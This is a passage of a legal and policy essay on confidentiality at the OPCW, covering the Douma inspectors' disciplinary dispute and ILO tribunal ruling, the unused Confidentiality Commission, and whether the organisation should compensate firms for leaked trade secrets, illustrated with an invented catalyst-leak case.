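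The OPCW has been more reserved in public when a state discloses the organisation's secrets. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain. Arias later told the Executive Council that he did not think the Technical Secretariat should get involved in public discussions with States Parties, and Al-Bab takes this as a reference to the Skripal disclosure. His caution is understandable because the OPCW depends on its members' cooperation. But he did not show the same caution towards the two inspectors, whose conclusions he described to member states as "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

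### Misconduct or dissent

The OPCW said Henderson and Whelan were not whistleblowers. Arias said that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and that they broke their obligations when they failed to persuade their colleagues. The Fact-Finding Mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, after both men had stopped working on the investigation. Besides protecting the OPCW's reputation, the secrecy rules kept witnesses and outside experts anonymous for their safety.

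Whelan believes the OPCW punished him for dissent. In March and April 2019 he wrote to Arias to complain that the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who had told the mission in 2018 that the deaths did not fit chlorine poisoning. Arias replied in June. By Whelan's account, Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement and did not address the complaint. In August, Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him reach Arias. They forwarded his email to the Director-General's chief of cabinet, who answered that Arias's instructions were to "not engage with this person". Whelan says the OPCW told him the same day that he was a suspect.

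According to Maté (2026), a journalist who has long supported the dissenting inspectors, the OPCW made the letters part of its case against Whelan, complaining that they contained Highly Protected information from the toxicologists. Whelan's secrecy agreement did forbid him to use such information after he left, and other people might open a letter on its way to the Director-General. But telling the head of the OPCW about the OPCW's own evidence seems to do little harm. Whelan also says the chief of cabinet's office suggested he put his concerns in a second letter and send it by post.

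Maté and Whelan treat the OPCW's complaint as an admission that it suppressed evidence. The complaint confirms that the public report did not include the toxicologists' information, but does not explain why. Al-Bab says the final report addressed most of the disputed material from Whelan's draft in light of further research. The OPCW team that reported in 2023 consulted another toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only a selection of witness accounts.

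The two accounts are partly compatible. An inspector can break secrecy rules because he believes his employer is hiding something, and the employer can punish a real breach partly because the inspector has become a nuisance. The evidence that Henderson disclosed secrets is strong, whatever his motives. Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) argues that his written testimony to the United Nations undercuts the OPCW's portrayal of him. Henderson himself rejected the word "whistleblower" in a video statement to an informal meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. He said he held the OPCW in the highest regard and was worried about specific management practices.

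Whelan has a better case that the OPCW treated him unfairly. The message from the chief of cabinet supports his claim that Arias did not want to hear from him, though a Director-General might have good reasons to avoid private contact with a suspect during an investigation. Some of the OPCW's arguments were also inconsistent. It told the tribunal that Whelan had no right to see certain papers in mid-July 2018 because he had handed over all his Douma material by 12 July. But Arias had written to him in 2019 that he remained part of the team until he completed the handover on 3 August 2018.

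The case also illustrates the Director-General's conflict of interest. Arias received Whelan's complaints about a report that Arias's own organisation had published. He then ordered the investigation into Whelan, announced its results and decided the punishment.

### The tribunal's ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears staff complaints against the OPCW and many other international organisations. These organisations have immunity from national courts, so the tribunal is often the only court open to their employees. Whelan says the dispute took six years.

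He won, in a judgment that Al-Bab dates to late 2025, about six months before it attracted attention. On 30 April 2026 Maté published an article by Whelan about the case, and other supporters soon took it up. A copy of a later Maté article on Transcend's website links to the ruling in the tribunal's database as Judgment 5122.

In the most specific account of the tribunal's reasoning, Almassian reports that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process before imposing sanctions. The tribunal set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions. The 2022 decision was probably the rejection of an internal appeal, since the tribunal normally requires employees to appeal internally first. The tribunal also ordered the OPCW to pay €2,000 in costs and €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for injuries such as distress or harm to reputation rather than lost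 income.

Almassian sides with Whelan, but Al-Bab, which is scathing about Whelan, gives the same sum and also says he won on due process. It adds that Whelan originally asked for €350,000, so he received about 6% of his claim.

Almassian does not explain how the OPCW failed to inform Whelan properly, but a plausible explanation is that the charge changed during the investigation. By Whelan's account, the OPCW told him in August 2019 that it suspected him of leaking Henderson's study. Six months later the investigators found insufficient evidence that he had sent the study to the website, but held him responsible for discussing secrets with colleagues. Whelan still says he was punished for supposedly contributing to the leak, while Maté mentions the letters to Arias. If the participants still disagree about what the charge was, Whelan may well not have known it in 2020. In that case, his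 questions about the scope of the investigation, which the OPCW treated as a refusal to cooperate, seem fairly reasonable.

Almassian, Al-Bab, Maté and Whelan do not mention the rule that lets the Director-General punish former staff without consulting the Joint Disciplinary Committee, so it is unclear whether the tribunal objected to it. Almassian describes a different fault, which concerns the accused person's need to know the charges. That need exists whether a committee or a single official decides the case, so the OPCW could probably correct the fault and still bypass the committee. But a committee might have noticed the problem in time, because its members would have had to ask exactly what Whelan was accused of doing.

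Accounts differ on what the OPCW must withdraw. Maté and Whelan say the tribunal told it to reverse the decision to punish Whelan, which fits Almassian's account. Al-Bab suggests the tribunal may have meant the whole investigation report, which was still on the OPCW's website when Al-Bab wrote about the ruling. The difference matters for Henderson because the report also contains the findings against him. The narrower reading seems more likely, since the case was an employment dispute about Whelan's punishment.

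The ruling did not decide what happened at Douma, and Almassian and Al-Bab agree on this despite disagreeing about almost everything else in the affair. The faulty procedure also does not show that Whelan kept the secrecy rules. The OPCW could in theory try to discipline him again after properly informing him of the charges. That decision would fall to Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, whom Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) identifies as Director-General. She would have little to gain from a new case more than eight years after Whelan left.

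### The accused employee and the injured firm

The tribunal awarded money to a man the OPCW had accused of a breach, as compensation for how the OPCW had treated him. Nobody received compensation for the leak itself, and the OPCW had named only itself as an injured party.

Something similar could happen in the catalyst case. Suppose the OPCW tells the inspector that it suspects him of selling the recipe. It cannot prove this, so it censures him instead for emailing notes to his private account, a charge it never put to him. He could complain to the tribunal and might win damages, even if he had sold the recipe. The firm in State A could not bring a case there, because the tribunal hears complaints about employment, and the tribunal would not consider the firm's $40 million loss in the inspector's case.

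The inspector's victory could weaken the firm's position. If State A wanted to press the OPCW or State B to act, its best evidence would be the OPCW's own finding that an inspector had mishandled the recipe. State B could answer that a court had set aside the punishment that was based on that finding. The firm therefore benefits if the OPCW treats the suspect fairly, though the firm has no say in the procedure.

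## The Confidentiality Commission and how little it has been used

If State A is dissatisfied with the Director-General's investigation, it can take its dispute with the OPCW to the Confidentiality Commission. Suppose the Director-General has found a violation, but no breach, by the inspector who emailed himself notes on the catalyst recipe. State A believes he sold the recipe to the competitor in State B, and wants the OPCW to compensate the firm for its $40 million loss. The Commission could examine the whole dispute and estimate the damage itself, but it could not order the OPCW to pay. There is no public sign that anyone has ever brought a case to the Commission.

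### The members

The Commission answers to the Conference, not the Director-General. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), it has 20 members, four from each of the organisation's five regions. Each region's governments try to agree on their four candidates, and the Conference holds a ballot if they cannot. Members serve two-year terms and may serve three in a row.

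Each State Party may nominate one person with experience in a relevant field, such as dispute resolution, data security or the chemical industry, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). Members serve in a personal capacity, but some are close to their governments. In November 2024 the Conference elected Iran's Ambassador Hadi Farajvand to chair one of its committees, according to the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024), and he is listed among the Commission members whose term began in May 2025. Diplomats are useful for negotiating a settlement, but a serving ambassador may find it hard to set aside his government's interests.

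Members must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about their impartiality, and the Commission can then exclude them from all or part of a case. Being a citizen of State B would probably not be enough to exclude a member. When Iran commented in 1998 on how the parties choose panel members, the Commission replied that a party was free to choose someone of its own nationality, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Commission* (1998).

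### Who can bring a dispute

The Commission can hear these disputes:

- **A State Party and the OPCW disagree about a breach.** One or more States Parties can start the case, or the Director-General can do so on the OPCW's behalf.
- **Two States Parties disagree about a matter of confidentiality.** Both must choose the Commission, and they start the case together.
- **The Conference refers some other dispute about confidentiality.** The Conference itself then starts the case.

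State A's complaint about the inspector is a dispute with the OPCW, so State A can start the case without anyone's permission. If it instead suspected officials in State B of passing on a document they had received from the OPCW, State B would have to agree to the case, or State A would have to persuade the Conference to refer it. The Conference normally meets once a year. The OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997) records that the Commission asked the Conference to let the Executive Council refer disputes instead, which would avoid the need for a special session. The 2013 procedures still mention only the Conference.

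The firm can never start a case, but it might be able to take part in one. The Commission may invite a third party to make written or oral submissions if it thinks that party has a "substantial interest" in the dispute. The procedures do not define a third party, but the firm would seem to qualify because it owns the recipe. It could then address the Commission directly, whereas in the Director-General's investigation it can advise only if State A nominates its representatives.

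The accused inspector is also a third party, and he too has no right to be heard. This is a weakness in the procedure because the Commission has to decide who was responsible for the breach. If it named him without hearing him, it would invite the kind of due process complaint that Brendan Whelan won against the OPCW.

### From the claim to the final report

State A begins by sending a statement of claim to the Commission's registry, the office that receives and keeps its documents. The claim describes the alleged breach and how the OPCW obtained the information. It must also assess the nature and amount of any actual or potential damage, and State A would include the firm's $40 million in that assessment. Finally, the claim must specify the remedy State A wants, which could be compensation, an apology, tighter rules for inspectors, or all of these.

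The procedures then set the following time limits.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW submits its defence | 30 days after receiving the claim |
| The Commission meets, if it decides to | 21 days after receiving the defence |
| The chair offers mediation | 21 days after the defence reaches State A |
| The mediator meets the parties | 15 days after they accept the mediator's proposals |
| The parties submit any settlement to the Commission | 20 days after signing it |
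| The Commission issues its final report | 30 days after the end of the fact-finding or conciliation hearing |

If nobody delays, State A and the OPCW could meet with a mediator a little over two months after the claim. But the procedures set no fixed limit on how long mediation or a hearing may last. The Commission sets a timetable for each case, and a party can ask for more time. The competitor could keep selling its product throughout.

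One or more of the Commission's members act as mediator and try to find a settlement that serves both sides' interests. The OPCW might offer to apologise, keep the inspector away from chemical plants, and ask State B to act against the competitor. State A might accept this if it cared more about preventing another leak than about the money. The parties would sign a written agreement, and the Commission would certify it.

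If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a fact-finding hearing without the OPCW's consent. It may appoint a five-member panel to hear the evidence. If both parties agree, they can try conciliation instead. Each side then nominates one member of a five-person panel, and the Commission appoints the other three. The panel recommends terms of settlement. Its report stands unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it.

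In a fact-finding hearing, each side must prove the facts it relies on, so State A still has to connect the inspector's notes with the competitor's catalyst. The Commission could help by demanding documents from the OPCW, appointing independent experts, or ordering measures to preserve evidence such as the contents of an inspector's laptop. But it cannot demand anything from the competitor, which is not a party to the case.

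The Commission can also require the Director-General to investigate further. This helps when an investigation ended too soon, but the Director-General heads the organisation that State A is now accusing, and the Commission has no investigators of its own.

The final report must state whether there was a breach, who was responsible, and the nature and amount of the damage, and it must recommend a remedy. The Director-General's report need not include an amount. Suppose the firm estimated its damage at $40 million because it expected to lose $8 million a year for five years. The OPCW might reply that the competitor would have discovered the catalyst within two years anyway. If so, the leak cost the firm only two years' profits, or $16 million. An expert could look for evidence of this in the competitor's earlier patents and scientific papers. The procedures prescribe no method for calculating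 damage, so the Commission would have to choose one.

The final report leaves out confidential information, which the Commission can put in a classified annex. State A could therefore probably show this report to the firm, but it may be unable to share the Director-General's full report.

### Why the Commission cannot order the OPCW to pay

The Commission only makes recommendations, and its final report sets a deadline for each party to say whether it accepts them. The OPCW could agree that the inspector leaked the recipe and still decline to pay. If the Commission thought the case grave or urgent enough, it could then send its report to the Executive Council. The Council might pressure the Director-General, but the governments on it help fund the OPCW and so would be contributing to any payment.

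Arbitration would give State A a binding decision, because the parties agree beforehand to accept the panel's ruling. Both sides must consent to it, so in practice it best suits two states that want to end a dispute. The procedures apply the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague that helps states resolve disputes. Those rules also cover cases between an international organisation and a state, so the OPCW could apparently take part in an arbitration. But it has little reason to agree to one, because the Confidentiality Annex excludes its liability for breaches by its staff.

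State A might also have to pay part of the cost of experts and hearings, and the OPCW could still reject the recommendations. In 1997 the Commission left it to the Conference to decide whether the parties or the OPCW should pay for proceedings, and the adopted rule makes the parties pay.

A favourable report would still have some value. If the Commission found that the inspector had caused a breach that damaged the firm, the Director-General would find it hard to argue that the conditions for waiving the inspector's immunity were not met. State A could also show the findings to State B when asking it to act against the competitor. But State B, which took no part in the case, could object that nobody had asked for its account.

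### A procedure without cases

The Commission prepared for its work with some care. In 1997 it asked for an outside registry because using the OPCW's Office of the Legal Adviser or another part of the Technical Secretariat could look like a conflict of interest. This was sensible, since the Legal Adviser's office also defends the OPCW in court, and in 2024 it represented the organisation before the ILO Administrative Tribunal, according to the OPCW (2025). The Permanent Court of Arbitration became the registry under an agreement signed in 1998. While that agreement was still a draft, the Commission recommended that the OPCW hand over all the keys and access codes to the registry's secure equipment once the court was satisfied with the installation.

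In May 2016 the OPCW announced that nobody had called on the Commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. This is the latest explicit statement, but it probably still holds. Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, told the members that they were well equipped to fulfil their responsibilities "if called upon". According to the OPCW's annual report for 2024, the Commission met for three days that May and discussed how it would continue working in extraordinary circumstances. The report mentions no dispute.

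Outsiders cannot easily check how often the Commission has been used. It has to report to the Conference every year on the categories of dispute it has considered and their outcomes, so any case should be reflected in those reports. But the list of documents on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page includes only the meeting reports from 1997 and 1998.

Because the members have had no real cases, they have practised through training and simulations. They held a day-long workshop on dispute resolution in 1998 and simulated disputes in 2016 and 2018. In 2024 they rehearsed a conciliation and an arbitration, with staff of the Permanent Court of Arbitration helping for the first time. Members can serve at most six years in a row, so the Commission has repeatedly trained people who left without hearing a case. If State A brought its claim now, it would probably be the first real claim any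 of the members had handled in that role.

The Commission's rules have also changed little. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) altered five rules, in each case to correct references to paragraphs of the Policy on Confidentiality. The Conference had revised the Policy exactly five years earlier, so the procedures had cited an out-of-date version for all that time, an error that a lawyer preparing a real case would have noticed.

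### Why nobody has used it

The reason for the lack of cases affects what, if anything, the OPCW should change. If serious leaks almost never happen, a stronger Commission would have little to do. If states know of leaks but don't approach the Commission because they think it is too weak, a stronger one might attract cases and give injured firms a better chance of compensation.

Serious leaks may well be rare, but the lack of cases before the Commission does not rule them out. The OPCW inspected industrial sites 200 times in 2024. If one such inspection in a thousand (an invented figure) led to the theft of a valuable secret, there would be one theft every five years on average, or five or six since 1997 at the same rate of inspection. It would not be surprising if none of those had reached the Commission, because a firm would have to notice the theft, suspect the inspectors, and persuade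 its government to act. The errors by states that the OPCW counted in 2023 had little impact, which also suggests that most breaches are not worth a formal dispute.

Leaks that nobody detects are the hardest possibility to assess. The firm in State A might see the rival product and blame a former employee, or assume that the competitor had good chemists. Researchers could look for such leaks by comparing plants that the OPCW had inspected with similar plants that it had not. This comparison is more feasible because the Convention requires the OPCW to choose many ordinary chemical plants for inspection partly at random. If rivals copied products from the inspected plants noticeably more often, inspections would be a likely cause. However, such a study could detect only frequent leaks, because one theft in a thousand inspections would be too rare to distinguish from copying that happens for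 other reasons.

Some disputes may have ended in private. States are expected to hold further consultations before going to the Commission, which encourages private settlement. A government might be satisfied if the OPCW moved an inspector to other work, and both sides would have reasons not to announce it. A large payment would be harder to hide, because an external auditor examines the OPCW's accounts. Private settlements could explain why some states never complained in public, but they are unlikely to have brought many firms substantial compensation.

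There is better evidence that a weak remedy discourages cases, since the OPCW did not use the Commission in at least one dispute that it knew about. Russia publicly disclosed the Skripal laboratory report in April 2018, and the source of the disclosure was obvious. The Director-General could have brought a case against Russia on the OPCW's behalf. Britain could have proposed one too, although Russia would have had to agree. The Commission met on 7 and 8 May, a few weeks after the disclosure, and carried out a simulated exercise (OPCW, 2018). Rarity, secrecy and a lack of detection cannot explain why this dispute did not reach the Commission.

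The Skripal disclosure involved a powerful state and a bitter political conflict, so it may be a poor guide to cases involving trade secrets. The Director-General's caution towards member states may also explain the decision, but a binding remedy might have made a confrontation seem more worthwhile. Without Russia's consent, the OPCW could have gained at most a report recommending that Russia behave differently.

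A firm also has reason to avoid the Commission because a case would put its secret at further risk. State A would have to show at least part of the recipe to members of the Commission, who come from every region of the world, and perhaps to registry staff and outside experts. To protect confidential information, hearings are private, members and experts sign secrecy agreements, and only those who need the information may see it. State A can also reject an expert who would examine its confidential information, but if it doesn't respond within seven days, it is taken to have consented. In 1998 the Commission itself considered the possibility of another leak and recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration discipline any employee who broke secrecy and, if appropriate, waive their immunity. If the competitor in State B is still the only rival with the recipe, the firm might reasonably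 prefer not to risk exposing it to others.

The most useful evidence would come from an anonymous survey asking governments and inspected firms whether they had ever suspected that an inspection led to a leak, whether they had complained, and how the matter ended. If hardly anyone had suspected a leak, serious ones would be either rare or well hidden. Reports of private settlements would show that the Director-General's office was settling disputes in the Commission's place. If many firms had asked for help but their governments had decided that a non-binding report was not worth the trouble, the main problem would be the weak remedy.

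## Why the OPCW owes no compensation for leaks

The OPCW would owe the firm in State A nothing, even if an investigation proved that an OPCW inspector had sold the catalyst recipe. Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" when "members of the Technical Secretariat" committed it. The paragraph makes no exception for deliberate sales, careless supervision or very large losses.

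Paragraph 22 removes the OPCW's liability, whereas immunity only keeps a claim out of national courts. The firm would therefore gain little even if the OPCW agreed to appear in court. The journal article *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* describes the OPCW's rules on this point as different from those of other international organisations.

### What paragraph 22 leaves open

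Paragraph 22 covers leaks by the OPCW's staff, but outsiders can steal secrets too. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. If a hacker copied the catalyst recipe through a software flaw that the OPCW had known about for a year and not fixed, State A could argue that the OPCW had broken its duty under Article VIII of the Convention to take "every precaution" to protect confidential information. The OPCW could reply that it acts only through its staff, that an employee neglected the flaw, and that paragraph 22 therefore applies.

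State A seems to have the better argument. Paragraph 19 of the Annex mentions both breaches of confidentiality and violations of the duty to protect information, while paragraph 22 mentions only breaches. An employee who forgets a software update has not disclosed anything. The fault might also lie with the Conference, which is not part of the Technical Secretariat, if it had refused to pay for better security. On the other hand, the negotiators finished the text in 1992 and may not have thought about hackers. A judge could conclude that they meant to protect the OPCW from all claims over leaks.

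No court is known to have decided the question. The Convention allows the Conference or the Executive Council, with the United Nations General Assembly's approval, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but neither has much reason to ask before a serious theft occurs.

It is also unclear whether paragraph 22 covers contractors. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality defines "staff members" to include consultants and other contracted personnel. If the same definition applies to paragraph 22, the OPCW is not liable for a leak by a contractor such as a computer technician from an outside company. But the Policy is a decision of the Conference and cannot amend the treaty, so State A could argue that the technician was never a member of the Technical Secretariat. Its argument would be stronger if the leak came from an outside laboratory that had analysed samples from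 the plant.

Paragraph 22 also does not forbid a voluntary payment. The Confidentiality Commission could recommend one, though its reports are not binding. The OPCW could pay without admitting that it had to. A Director-General would presumably want the Conference's approval before giving a company $40 million.

### How the negotiators left compensation unsettled

The states that signed the Convention set up a Preparatory Commission to work out the details before the treaty came into force. In December 1994, the Commission's staff circulated a discussion paper on liability for breaches, which the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* summarises. They reasoned that if the OPCW was not liable, it was necessary to determine who was, so that victims could be compensated. They suggested a resolution that would make each State Party responsible for "making recompense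 for damage inflicted on persons on its territory" by OPCW staff who breached confidentiality during verification.

Under this proposal, the firm's own government, State A, would have owed it the $40 million, and no one's immunity would have blocked the claim. But State A would have paid for the misconduct of an inspector it had neither hired nor supervised, while State B, whose company profited, would have paid nothing. Countries with large chemical industries would have carried most of the risk. That may be why governments did not readily accept the idea.

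The Preparatory Commission's expert group on confidentiality discussed in February 1995 whether states might take on this responsibility. By June it had made no progress, and the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995) records that nobody had made a further proposal on compensation. The group was short of time and spent most of it on other tasks, including the draft Policy on Confidentiality. After a general discussion of compensation, it agreed that the staff and national governments should study the matter before the group returned to it.

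The group planned to take up compensation at its next meeting, along with two questions about national jurisdiction, and asked its chairman, Antony Taubman of Australia, to continue informal consultations in the meantime. It also warned that approving the draft Policy would not make these tasks less urgent.

The Preparatory Commission adopted the draft Policy the following month. There are few traces of the compensation question after that. The OPCW's index lists a June 1996 note about a workshop on the legal aspects of breaches and a ninth report by the expert group that October, but does not describe their contents. In its final report of April 1997, the Preparatory Commission recommended that the Conference adopt the Policy. The report's passage on confidentiality does not mention compensation. The Conference adopted the Policy in May.

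In 1995, the expert group explained that the draft Policy did not deal with compensation because it concerned the OPCW's own operations and its relations with states, not what states should do internally. Compensation was then one of three tasks the group still expected to finish. The OPCW kept the explanation almost word for word in the 2017 version of the Policy, where it served as the rule.

The Policy allows states and the OPCW to settle the matter in bilateral agreements "if necessary or desirable in particular cases", and State A could try to negotiate one before any inspection. However, this provision refers to the responsibilities of states, so an agreement would more naturally require State A to compensate its own firms than require the OPCW to do so.

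A few years later, negotiators drafting a protocol to create an inspection body for the Biological Weapons Convention took a different approach. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) analysed the draft's confidentiality provisions. The draft would have let a state bring a dispute because a breach had damaged one of its companies, and its confidentiality provisions contained no equivalent of paragraph 22. Some text, not yet agreed, would have allowed a waiver of the organisation's own immunity. The negotiations collapsed in 2001, so these rules were never tested.

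### What the OPCW would owe without paragraph 22

In 2011 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on the responsibility of international organisations. The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission acknowledged that some of them rest on little practice. They are still the best guide to what the OPCW might owe if paragraph 22 did not exist.

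An organisation is responsible under the articles if an act counts as its own and breaks one of its international obligations. It must then make full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation or paying compensation for any loss that can be expressed in money. Restoration is impossible once a competitor has learned a recipe. Compensation includes lost profits if the claimant can establish them. The firm's loss is mainly lost profits, so State A could in principle claim the $40 million on the firm's behalf.

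State A would first have to show that the inspector's conduct counted as the OPCW's. An employee's act counts if he acted in an official capacity and within the organisation's overall functions, even if he disobeyed instructions. An inspector who emailed notes from the plant to his private account was probably acting in an official capacity, because he was recording what he saw on an inspection. If he later sold the notes during a holiday in State B, the sale would look like a private act. State A would then have to base its claim on the email, or on the OPCW's failure to supervise him.

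The distinction between official and private acts also affects the inspector's immunity, which covers only his official acts once he leaves State A. Without paragraph 22, the OPCW would be responsible only for official acts, and the firm could sue the inspector for private ones. Paragraph 22 removes the OPCW's liability, so if the leak was an official act, neither the OPCW nor the inspector has to pay unless the Director-General waives the inspector's immunity.

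Special rules, including an organisation's own rules on its relations with its members, take precedence over the articles, and paragraph 22 is a clear example. Another article stops an organisation from using its internal rules to justify not making reparation, but it does not affect rules between an organisation and its members. It therefore does not help State A, which accepted paragraph 22 when it joined the Convention.

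A special rule displaces the general law only on the matters it covers, and paragraph 22 concerns liability for breaches by staff. State A could therefore still argue that the OPCW must end a continuing breach, for example by removing the recipe from a database that too many employees can open. It could also ask for an apology or a promise of better safeguards. Whether it could claim money after a theft by hackers would depend on the disputed meaning of paragraph 22.

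The firm could not turn to the OPCW's members instead. Under the articles, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act. The state must have accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it. The resolution that the Preparatory Commission's staff suggested in 1994 would have been such an acceptance.

### Suing the OPCW in a national court

The firm might still try to sue. Its best precedent in Europe is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1999. Two contractors at a European Space Agency centre in Darmstadt had asked German labour courts to recognise them as the agency's employees. The German courts upheld the agency's immunity, and the men complained that they had been denied access to a court. The European Court ruled against them, but it treated as a material factor whether they had reasonable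 alternative means of protecting their rights. It found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the firms that had hired them out.

The firm in State A could point out that it has no comparable alternative, since neither the ILO Administrative Tribunal nor the Confidentiality Commission would accept a case from it. State A's judges would have to take this argument seriously if the European Convention on Human Rights binds the state.

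They could still reject it. In 2013 the European Court considered a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica in 1995. The relatives had sued the United Nations in the Netherlands, and the Court held that the lack of an alternative does not automatically defeat immunity. That case involved peacekeepers acting under a Security Council mandate, and a court might be less deferential to the OPCW. But *Waite and Kennedy* concerns access to a court for people with an arguable legal right, and the OPCW would answer that, under paragraph 22, the firm has no right to compensation from it.

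American courts have also upheld immunity when victims had nowhere else to bring their claims. In 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, almost certainly because sewage from a United Nations base had contaminated a river, and killed nearly 10,000 people. A 1946 treaty requires the United Nations to provide a way to settle private claims against it, but in 2013 it refused to consider the victims' claims. They sued in New York, arguing that the organisation could not breach this obligation and keep its immunity, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2016.

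Later that year, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to the Haitian people and announced a plan to raise about $400 million to fight cholera and help those who had suffered most. Governments contributed only a small part of the money. The case suggests that public pressure can lead an organisation to offer help without a court order, though a chemical company that lost a trade secret would attract far less sympathy. It also suggests that victims may receive little if payment depends on donations.

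*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* looked more promising for claimants. Indian fishermen and farmers sued the corporation, the World Bank branch that lends to private businesses, over pollution from a coal-fired power station it had helped finance. In 2019 the United States Supreme Court held that organisations covered by an American law of 1945 have the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over their commercial activities. Many lawyers had believed the law gave such organisations almost complete immunity.

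The claimants still lost, because lower courts found that their case was essentially about the running of a power station in India, not commercial activity in the United States. The firm in State A would have a harder case, because inspecting a chemical plant under a treaty is not a commercial activity. The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it a different level of immunity.

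The International Law Commission has been working since 2022 on a project about disputes involving international organisations, led by the Austrian lawyer August Reinisch. Its draft guidelines, provisionally adopted in 2024, recommend wider access to arbitration and courts for disputes between organisations and states. Reinisch's 2025 report addressed disputes with private parties, such as the firm. Guidelines would not bind the OPCW or cancel paragraph 22, but they could strengthen the case for giving injured firms somewhere to bring a claim.

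### Whether the OPCW should be liable

One reason to protect the OPCW is its small budget, which has been around €80 million a year. A single payment of $40 million would use up nearly half of it. The organisation would have to ask its members for more money or carry out fewer inspections. If State A normally paid a tenth of the budget, it would contribute $4 million towards its own firm's compensation, and countries with no connection to the leak would pay most of the rest.

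This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a weaker one against any liability at all. If a $40 million theft happened about once every five years, the invented rate used earlier, the average cost would be $8 million a year, or roughly a tenth of the budget. That is expensive but not ruinous. A limit of $10 million per leak would reduce the average to $2 million a year. The United Nations set a precedent for such limits in 1998, when the General Assembly capped the organisation's compensation for most deaths and injuries caused by peacekeeping operations at $50,000 per person.

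Liability might also help states that want to obstruct inspections. A government hiding a chemical weapons programme could claim that inspectors had stolen secrets from its plants, and the OPCW would have to spend money and staff time defending itself. The OPCW might even have to reveal how it chooses what to inspect. Governments can already make false allegations, which the Director-General has to investigate, but the prospect of compensation would give them more reason to do so. Requiring solid evidence early and making the losing side pay the costs would discourage some of these claims, but a rich state determined to cause trouble might not mind the expense.

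Liability could also make inspectors timid. An inspector who knows that a mistake could cost the OPCW millions may not ask for a sensitive production record, even though it could reveal a diversion of chemicals. Managers worried about the budget would probably encourage this caution. The risk would be smaller if the OPCW were liable only for deliberate or careless disclosures, because asking for relevant records and handling them properly would not expose it to a claim.

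Pearson and Sims had a broader objection to the draft biological weapons protocol. They thought that even having to consider waiving the organisation's immunity would discredit it so badly that it would cease to be effective. They may be right that such a scandal would be damaging, but the leak itself would cause much of the damage. The World Bank's founding treaty allows some lawsuits against it, and the bank has kept working, although its disputes with lenders are more routine than a claim that an inspector sold secrets. An organisation can also accept liability without appearing in a national court, for instance by agreeing to arbitration.

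The main argument for liability is that an organisation that does not pay for leaks has less reason to prevent them. For example, a security system that cost $1 million a year and reduced the annual chance of a $40 million leak from 10% to 5% would prevent an average loss of $2 million a year, so it would be worth buying. Without liability, the OPCW would bear the whole cost while chemical firms received the benefit. If the OPCW had to compensate firms for their losses, it would save the $2 million itself.

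Liability would probably do less to make the OPCW careful than it does for a private company. The OPCW has no shareholders to lose money, and its managers could pass the bill to the member states. It has other reasons to be careful, since a serious leak would harm its reputation and might end the Director-General's career. Governments with large chemical industries can also press for better security when they approve the budget. Liability would add to these incentives, but there is no good evidence about how much.

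Compensation might also make companies more willing to cooperate, because a firm that expects to bear any loss itself has a reason to hide as much as it can and argue over every document. But companies may cooperate simply because national law requires it. If many were obstructing inspections because of paragraph 22, governments would probably have reopened the question of compensation by now.

A stronger argument for compensation is fairness. The firm has to admit inspectors so that everyone can be more confident that nobody is making chemical weapons. If a leak then costs it $40 million, one company bears a very large share of the cost of a public benefit. Governments often compensate landowners for land taken to build a road for much the same reason. This argument does not depend on whether compensation would change anyone's behaviour.

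Fairness does not require the OPCW itself to pay. The member states could create a separate fund, pay into it according to the size of their chemical industries, and limit the amount available for each leak. The OPCW would keep its inspection budget, and State A would not bear the whole loss, whereas under the 1994 proposal it would have. The fund would do little to make the OPCW more careful unless the organisation paid part of each claim. Someone would also have to decide whether a leak had occurred and how much it had cost, which the Confidentiality Commission could already do.

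### What the firm in State A can recover

At most, the firm could realistically hope for a voluntary payment from the OPCW. Even if a hacker stole the recipe, State A would have an arguable claim but no court with clear authority to decide it.

The firm could sue the inspector if he had no immunity or the Director-General waived it for a civil case. The inspector might have to hand over what the competitor paid him. But hardly any international civil servant has $40 million, so even a complete victory would leave most of the loss uncovered.

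The competitor in State B is a better target because it has no immunity and probably has more money. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect trade secrets, including against companies that acquire a secret when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone obtained it through a breach of confidence. The firm could ask a court in State B for damages and for an order that the competitor stop using the catalyst.

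The firm would still have to prove how the competitor got the recipe, and it cannot force the OPCW to hand over its files or an inspector to testify about his official work. If the firm also lost in State B, it could ask its own government for compensation, and whether it received any would depend on State A's national law.

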